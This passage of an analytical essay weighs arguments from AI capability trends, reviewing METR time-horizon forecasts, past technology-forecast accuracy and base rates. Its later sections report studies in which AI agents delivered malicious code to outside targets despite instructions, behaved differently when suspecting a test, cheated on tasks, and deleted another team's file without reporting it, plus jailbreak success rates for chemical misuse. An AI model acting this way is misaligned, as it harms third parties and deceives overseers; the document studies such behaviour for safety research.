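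This story is reasonable and explains how a series of temporary surges could look like one steady exponential. Ge and colleagues also prove that when several staggered S-curves are multiplied together, growth continues until the last one bends, although it slows each time one of them levels off. They call the paper a competing hypothesis rather than a rigorous forecast, and they warn that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's and were tested only on the data used to fit them.

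The date at which the single S-curve bends depends heavily on how error is measured. The S-curve fit minimises the squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR's exponential fit minimises the squared error in its logarithm. In the S-curve fit, a 10% error for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes counts as 16² = 256. Predicting 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4 counts as only 4² = 16, even though the prediction is twice the measured value. The last few models, which cover about a year, therefore largely determine the curve. The fit also uses non-linear least squares, whose estimates of the ceiling varied wildly in Wagenvoort's simulations. The better fit reported for the S-curve is therefore weak evidence that growth was about to stop.

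### How the predictions fared

The single S-curve failed within months. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the bend. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed bend with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. METR's later figure for Claude Mythos Preview was far higher.

The simple exponential also did badly. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The table starts from GPT-5 in August 2025 and projects nine months ahead.

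| Basis of the forecast | Time horizon in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | At most about 4.6 hours |
| Doubling every 210 days | 5.6 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | 9.3 hours |
| METR's measurement of Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |

The two-part model belongs roughly in the second row, because it was still following METR's exponential in May. Only the faster doubling time gives a figure inside the measured interval. METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 between the two measurements, so the comparison isn't exact, but the interval's lower bound is nearly twice the S-curve's ceiling. Ge and colleagues were right to doubt that the historical exponential would hold, but progress was faster than it predicted.

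The two-part model is harder to test, because it departs from the exponential only in July 2026, and METR's series on the old tasks ended in May. Later evidence comes from other measures. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days after the predicted bend in reasoning. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This is little evidence for or against a plateau, because an S-curve slows gradually and METR's hardest tasks couldn't establish the limit of what the model could do.

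The autumn results are more informative. In a September evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check, relying partly on information from Anthropic. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the previous record of 169 and ahead of the earlier trend. On 17 November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied this score. On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues, using METR's new tasks, concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

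Epoch's result is the strongest evidence against the two-part model. By the time an S-curve reaches its bend, its percentage growth has already fallen to half its early rate, and it keeps falling. Steady exponential growth in the time horizon corresponds to a roughly straight line on Epoch's index, so a slowdown in reasoning should have flattened the line by the summer of 2026. Instead, a new model in November scored above the line. Epoch had found the best score rising by about 14 points a year, so the five points between the two records represent about four months of progress at that rate. The gain is far too small to count as a trend break in AI Impacts' sense, but it is in the opposite direction from a plateau.

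One model's score can be a fluke, and five months is a short time to see a curve flatten. The index also measures performance on benchmarks, and Hong found that even the two top models fell short at Epoch's own work. The curve could still level off much higher than the plateau Ge and colleagues fitted, as the first table in this section would suggest for any quantity that is still growing quickly.

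Their exception for breakthroughs also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If progress continues, a defender can say that a new method, such as using AI to do AI research, has started its own S-curve. That might be true, but unless the defender says in advance what would count as a breakthrough, the hypothesis fits both a plateau and continued growth, so the likelihood ratio of either result is close to 1.

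### Projecting from the latest data

The choice between Greenblatt's two doubling times matters more for longer projections. Doubling every 135 days gives a time horizon about twice as long as doubling every 210 days after one year, about seven times as long after three years, and about 28 times as long after five. The faster rate came from less than a year of data, so it is much less certain than the historical rate, even though it gave the better forecast for May 2026.

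Projected dates are less sensitive to these differences than projected levels are. METR predicted in its original study that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. If a working month is about 167 hours, a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 would reach that length in August 2027 at the faster rate and in April 2028 at the slower one. Using both ends of METR's interval for Mythos Preview widens the range to between December 2026 and about November 2028. An uncertainty of more than sixfold in the starting level, combined with the disagreement about the growth rate, changes the date by about two years, because a fast-growing quantity soon makes up a difference in level.

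This range covers only those two sources of uncertainty. It assumes that growth stays exponential and that the time horizon remains a meaningful measure well beyond 16 hours, the point at which METR's old measurements became unreliable. The measurements up to May 2026 can't rule out that growth will level off and the time horizon will never reach 167 hours.

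## How past claims about technological direction turned out

Researchers have also checked how many published forecasts came true. These forecasts rest on what the forecasters believed about cases, causes and timing, so their record is a better guide to trend arguments than a hindcast of a fitted curve. Reported success rates range from under 10% to almost 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how reviewers scored the forecasts.

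### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (an absurd one). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The share was about 80% in computing and communication and below 50% in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the worst included human hibernation for months at a time.

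Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a sustained trend to extend. He formed this explanation after seeing which fields had done well, but later evidence on other forecasts shows a similar gap between fields.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. Muehlhauser (2017) notes that their book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, and that they would have bet on these at odds of up to five to one. They must therefore have given each of the 100 innovations on their first list a probability above 83%. When the futurist Hines scored the first list again, 49% had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close, so a lenient judge could have reported 74%.

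Older forecasts did about as badly. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and that specialists in a subject predicted it no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. This matters for AI because much of the argument about it concerns effects.

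In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

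Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Experts may simply have picked safer events, but the distinction is still useful. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that a computer would beat the champion, but it happened in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

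The most favourable review is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two officials of the US Army's research laboratory. It covers 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. This difference is the later evidence for Albright's pattern.

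Much of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from the scoring rules. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and an army had one working in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the vehicle existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their permitted window opened only in 2012. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements too vague to judge and had no way to penalise forecasters for important technologies that nobody had predicted. When they counted every statement that pointed to a promising line of research as a success, whether or not the technology existed yet, the success rate rose to 89%.

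### Why these reviews teach so little

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead, and concluded that the historical record provides little evidence either way. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 promised "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they would have to be. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time could have been well calibrated, at 50% confidence, or badly overconfident, at 90%. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to show whether the forecasts were hard. A forecaster could get a perfect record with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Few forecasters had reason to expect that anyone would check their accuracy.

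He also noticed that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Both groups are making trend arguments about forecasting, with the same selection problems as lists of old panics.

Open Philanthropy funded a larger review by the team behind the earlier one. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covered 423 forecasts from government reports and similar documents, and found that forecasts based on trend analysis, whether quantitative or qualitative, were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. However, the study treated every forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first happen, which produced odd results in many cases, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

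Who scores the predictions can matter even more than the scoring rule. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 127 of his 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu scored the same list in *Futurist predictions* and got 7%. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists rather than picking Kurzweil for his failures, and nobody on that list did well. But Luu graded alone, and with the two scores differing twelvefold, neither is much use as a base rate.

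### A test of reasoning from precedents

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, came closer to testing the kind of argument Aristotle described. They wrote short, disguised accounts of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. They then asked experts to pick the actual outcome of each from a list of three to six.

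Some experts used only their judgement to forecast how a new conflict would end. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity to the new conflict from 0 to 10, and noted which of the possible outcomes for the new conflict its outcome most resembled. The researchers then used the outcome noted for the most similar conflict as the forecast. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time and the forecasts from analogies 46%, compared with 28% for random guessing.

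Experts who thought of two or more analogies were accurate 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. But each forecast used only the closest analogy, except to break ties, so this doesn't show that a longer list makes a stronger argument. When Green and Armstrong chose the outcome that most of the analogies pointed to, accuracy fell to 40%. Perhaps a longer list helped because it was more likely to contain a good match, or perhaps people who can recall several similar conflicts know more about conflicts. The researchers hadn't assigned people to groups at random, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

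The experts also made their own predictions after listing their cases. In the 22 instances where they went against their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time. The mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

This is modest support for arguing from precedents, since more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, and in the nurses' dispute unaided judgement was more accurate, by 73% to 57%. The procedure also differs from a typical trend argument because the experts listed and rated cases for a researcher who had no stake in which conclusion the cases supported, whereas a writer with a thesis usually knows the conclusion before choosing the cases.

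### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasts about AI are better documented than most, because several groups have asked precise questions, collected probabilities and waited for the outcomes. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict scores on AI benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, badly underestimated progress. By the second year the AI experts had adjusted, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

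A larger tournament in 2022 gave a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 169 people took part, and 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

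The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither individuals nor the median forecast, which was much better than the typical individual's, beat a formula that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, for which simple extrapolation is hard to improve on.

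Predictions by people close to the AI safety movement have also been scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made predictions around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

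| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
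| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The second figures in the first two rows include o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was running. The revenue forecast missed partly because its baseline was already several months out of date. The forecasters did well on benchmarks, except on hacking, where they clearly expected too little progress. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how worried the public would become. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so forecasting next year's benchmarks well doesn't show whose long-range timeline is right.

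Some longer forecasts have resolved early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The survey covered 277 experts in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In November 2026, one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. The median expert was right that this was more likely than not, but a constant yearly chance that adds up to 60% by the end of 2040 gives only about 7% by November 2026, so the timing should have surprised most of the experts.

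The panel has been raising its expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), members forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply a probability of roughly 40% by 2050.

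The same survey asked for the longest task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, on METR's scale. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Most of these misses have been in the same direction, with AI doing better than forecast. Correcting new forecasts for this would be another trend argument. The misses are weaker evidence for it than the same number of independent misses would be, because better language models raised the scores on most of these tests. A correction could also go too far, since the 2025 survey's median forecast for software repair was too high.

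### Lists of what AI cannot do

Sceptics have often argued from a list of failures. A well-known example is "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Marcus pointed to language models that produced falsehoods and toxic text, and argued that larger models were getting better at predicting words without coming to understand them. He suggested that the gains from scale might already be reaching a limit, and called for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules.

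This failed as a forecast that progress was about to stall. FrontierMath was designed to be extremely hard for AI, but QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of its hardest tier. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, which is much closer to what Marcus meant by comprehension. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz reported scores of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up, and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

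Marcus can be partly defended. He said that scale alone would not be enough, and much of the later progress came from training models to reason. His complaint about reliability has also held up better than his headline claim, since even the top two models fell short in Hong's trial on real work at Epoch AI. But he specified no test or date in the essay, so a defender can choose afterwards which part of it to judge.

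Marcus did better later in 2022, when he offered to bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. He named five tasks and said he would lose if AI managed at least three of them. Because he said beforehand what would count against him, both sides will learn something from the result, whoever wins. The tasks included working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. AI has made a lot of progress on the proofs. Axiom Math announced in October 2026 that dozens of agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. Robots still can't cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

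A list of current failures is weak evidence about the direction of AI progress, even when every item is true. People build new benchmarks from tasks that current models can't do, so models score close to zero at first whether progress is fast or slow. How long the scores stay low is more informative, and for ARC-AGI-3 it was a matter of months. A list from several years ago would be stronger evidence that AI has reached a limit if models still failed at most of its items.

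Lists of fallen benchmarks have the opposite fault, since they leave out the kitchens.

### Promises and warnings that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2022, when Marcus opened his essay with the remark. AI was getting better at reading images, but Hinton extended that trend to a job that involves much more.

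Kurzweil misjudged how fast life expectancy was already rising. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade, so most of his readers would live to see the Singularity. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date when people would gain more than a year every year to 2029, 18 years later than he first predicted.

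Warnings have come too early as well. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Fraudsters now commonly use text generated by much better models. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but much more accurate about the technology in general. It can't be scored as a forecast, because OpenAI didn't specify a date or a quantity.

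*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a fair reviewer then has to score every dated version rather than pick the one that looks best or worst in hindsight.

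### Starting from a base rate

Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli schools. The team members estimated that they would finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced of them how similar teams had fared. The man said that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years, though he hadn't used this knowledge in his own estimate. The project took eight years.

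A reader can assess a trend argument in the same way, by starting with how often similar claims came true and then asking how much the list of developments adds. A list with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a claim's probability from 50% to 75%. If the claim began at 20%, the same list raises it only to 43%, like the chance of fever in the waiting-room example, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

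The reviews above offer several starting points.

| Reference class | Success rate | After a likelihood ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasts over ten years ahead, right about the date (Fye and colleagues) | 14% | 33% |
| Innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely (Albright) | 45% | 71% |
| Military technologies that would exist by 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | 76% | 90% |

The choice of reference class changes the answer more than most arguments about the list itself would. The wording of the claim should determine which class to use. "AI will automate most research in about 2038" belongs with the first row, and "AI will be able to do so by 2045" is closer to the third. If two reference classes fit equally well, the answer should be a range.

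Adjusting the 45% for a new list of developments can also count the same evidence twice. Kahn and Wiener had reasons for each of their hundred innovations, including recent developments that pointed toward it, so their 45% is the success rate of claims that already had such support. A reader who starts from it should apply a ratio of 3 only if the new list is three times as strong as the evidence usually behind such forecasts. For an ordinary list, the ratio is near 1 and the estimate stays at about 45%.

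None of these studies measured how often trend arguments succeed, which would be the ideal starting point for judging a new one. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti scored predictions without asking whether the forecaster had argued from a list of cases. Mullins sorted forecasts by method, but used broad groups and a doubtful scoring rule. Green and Armstrong tested analogies, and found almost no earlier tests when they looked in 2004. So no one can claim that arguments of this form usually succeed or that they usually fail. Until someone measures their success rate, the prior has to come from the subject of the claim. The weight given to the list is a judgement that the writer should state as a number and defend.

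Counting how often trend arguments turned out to be right would be tedious but not hard. Researchers could collect every trend argument from a few publications in fixed years, record each argument's prediction before looking up the outcome, and compare the results with forecasts on the same questions by people who hadn't seen the list of developments. If the arguments were right 60% of the time and the comparison forecasts 50%, researchers would need about 400 of each to detect the difference reliably.

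## From a trend to a conclusion about danger or safety

A trend can be real and continue without supporting the conclusion a writer draws from it. The average new car in the United States has almost twice the horsepower it had in 1975, yet deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than half. Someone who correctly predicted the rise in horsepower and inferred more deaths per mile would have been wrong, because brakes, roads and seat-belt habits changed too.

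Some people conclude from rising AI capabilities, or from a series of small failures, that a catastrophe is coming. Others conclude that AI is safe because a series of releases has not caused a disaster.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A disaster caused by an AI agent requires more than the ability to cause it:

expected disasters = opportunities × chance the agent tries × chance it succeeds × chance nobody stops it

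As agents become more capable, their attempts are more likely to succeed, and they get more opportunities because people hand more work to better systems. How often an agent tries depends on its propensities, which can rise or fall from one model to the next.

The AI Security Institute studied this by replaying its own July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task just before the attack, this time with a simulated internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 signs that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 signs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it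 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's answers to direct questions were much better than its behaviour. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between answers and behaviour depended on how the researchers worded the question, but a model's answers are clearly poor evidence of what it will do deep into a difficult task. Steadily better answers from a series of models would therefore not show that their behaviour was improving.

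The researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked at the written reasoning from runs where a model made no such attempt.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
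| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Attacks became more common with each new OpenAI model, but much rarer in the Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's models, or only at Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, would have concluded that more capable models attack more.

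Two models never tried to deliver malicious code, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly saw practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might get past those obstacles, so a model inclined to attack can have a low attack rate until it becomes more capable. How often a model attacks also depends on the situation. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in the replays, which started just before it, though they almost never reached that point in the exercises.

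Anthropic's newer models may have behaved better because they suspected that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. They suspected this far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The institute says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

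A rough calculation suggests that Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in nearly every run for those suspicions to explain the whole drop in the attack rate, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3%. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down. But if it suspected one in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be about 3%, only a twentieth of Mythos 5's.

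GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such attacks seriously, because in July Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

A second set of results compares more companies. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9.1-gigabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting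 it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, were therefore among those that cheated least. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, released within a week of each other, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

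This is good evidence that a model can be highly capable without cheating often. It isn't evidence that cheating is declining, because it compares different companies' models at one time. The 0.8% figure also doesn't measure the rate of cheating in ordinary use, because the scenarios are meant to offer opportunities to cheat.

A model's low propensity to cause harm offers less protection when a person supplies the intent. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon needs the model to comply only once, and can keep asking. Gray Swan puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Rising capability is therefore more direct evidence of danger from misuse than of danger from agents acting on their own, although succeeding in such a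 test falls far short of producing a working weapon.

### When small failures predict large ones

Cawley (2026) covers Gray Swan's results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Factory safety managers have made the same inference, from minor failures to serious ones, for almost a century.

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. In 1969 Frank Bird published another ratio, based on about 1.75 million accident reports and on interviews with workers. For every serious injury, he reported 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Drawn as layers, these ratios form the accident pyramid, with serious injuries at the top. Many managers concluded that reducing the minor incidents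 at the base would also reduce the serious injuries.

Critics attacked both the data and the inference. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody could find Heinrich's original records and that Heinrich described the ratio differently in different editions. An explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 showed how the inference can fail. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Measures that reduce personal injuries, such as handrails and safety goggles, don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel.

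The pyramid is more reliable when the small and large accidents share a cause. Linda Bellamy analysed about 23,000 workplace accidents in the Netherlands and found that the proportion of fatal accidents varied greatly between types of hazard. Minor accidents were informative about major ones of the same type. A fall from a low ladder provides some evidence about falls from roofs, but little about explosions.

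Counts of AI incidents have a pyramid of their own. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 unverified reports from users by severity:

| Harm | Reports | For each severe report |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 12 |
| Minor | 1,373 | 11 |
| Significant | 618 | 5 |
| Severe | 121 | 1 |

This pyramid is much steeper than Heinrich's, probably because few people report an agent that did no damage. The data also contain no catastrophes, so they can't supply a ratio of severe incidents to catastrophes. The figures give no reason to expect that each further level would continue to be a fifth as common as the one below.

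Cheating and hacking may have a common cause in training. In Anthropic's experiment, training that rewarded cheating also led to simulated attacks, which is better evidence of a common cause than the shape of any pyramid. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to check for worse behaviour, but nobody has published a figure for how much worse behaviour a given cheating rate predicts. Researchers could look for one by running Gray Swan's test and the institute's 100 exercises on the same 20 models, then checking whether the models that cheat most also attack most. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and never delivered an attack in the institute's, but that is only one data point.

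Interpreting a near miss also requires knowing what prevented the harm. In the British incident, the malicious code failed because the maintainer rejected it. The same attempt would have been much less alarming if an automatic check had blocked the code and three more safeguards had been in place behind that check.

People often treat near misses as evidence of safety. In experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people steering an imaginary Mars rover were more willing to drive through a dust storm if they knew that earlier storms had done no damage, even though everyone was given the same odds of failure.

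### Ten safe releases

Safe experience does count for something. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much under one set of assumptions. Suppose every release of a new AI model has the same unknown chance *p* of causing a disaster, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *n* releases without a disaster, the chance of one at the next release is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

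with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After ten safe releases, that is 1 in 12.

The figure of 1 in 12 is not a reasonable estimate of the risk from AI, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of disaster at the first release, which few people would accept. A similar calculation that starts from an average risk of 1 in 100 gives 1 in 110 after ten safe releases. Ten safe releases are strong evidence against a 50% risk per release, but they barely help to distinguish a 1% risk from none.

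The bigger problem is the assumption that all releases are alike. Companies release new models largely because the new models can do things the old ones couldn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the next 20 releases will reach a level of capability at which disaster strikes, with each release equally likely to be the first to reach it, and a 50% chance that none of the 20 is dangerous.

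| Safe releases so far | Chance that a dangerous level lies ahead | Chance of disaster at the next release | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Each safe release makes it less likely that there is any danger at all, as sceptics say. But it also makes the next release more likely to be dangerous, because fewer levels remain at which the danger could begin. The same record can therefore justify both a sceptic's growing doubt that a dangerous level exists and a safety advocate's growing concern about the next release.

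The table counts every release equally. Ten minor updates add much less capability than one large advance, so anyone arguing from a safe record should say how much capability grew over that period. Companies also test models before release and sometimes delay them, so a safe record may partly reflect these precautions, as with Y2K.

### The charge of crying wolf

The blogger Scott Alexander defends repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024). In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. None of the doctor's warnings was a failed prediction, because the doctor claimed only that the next dose might be dangerous.

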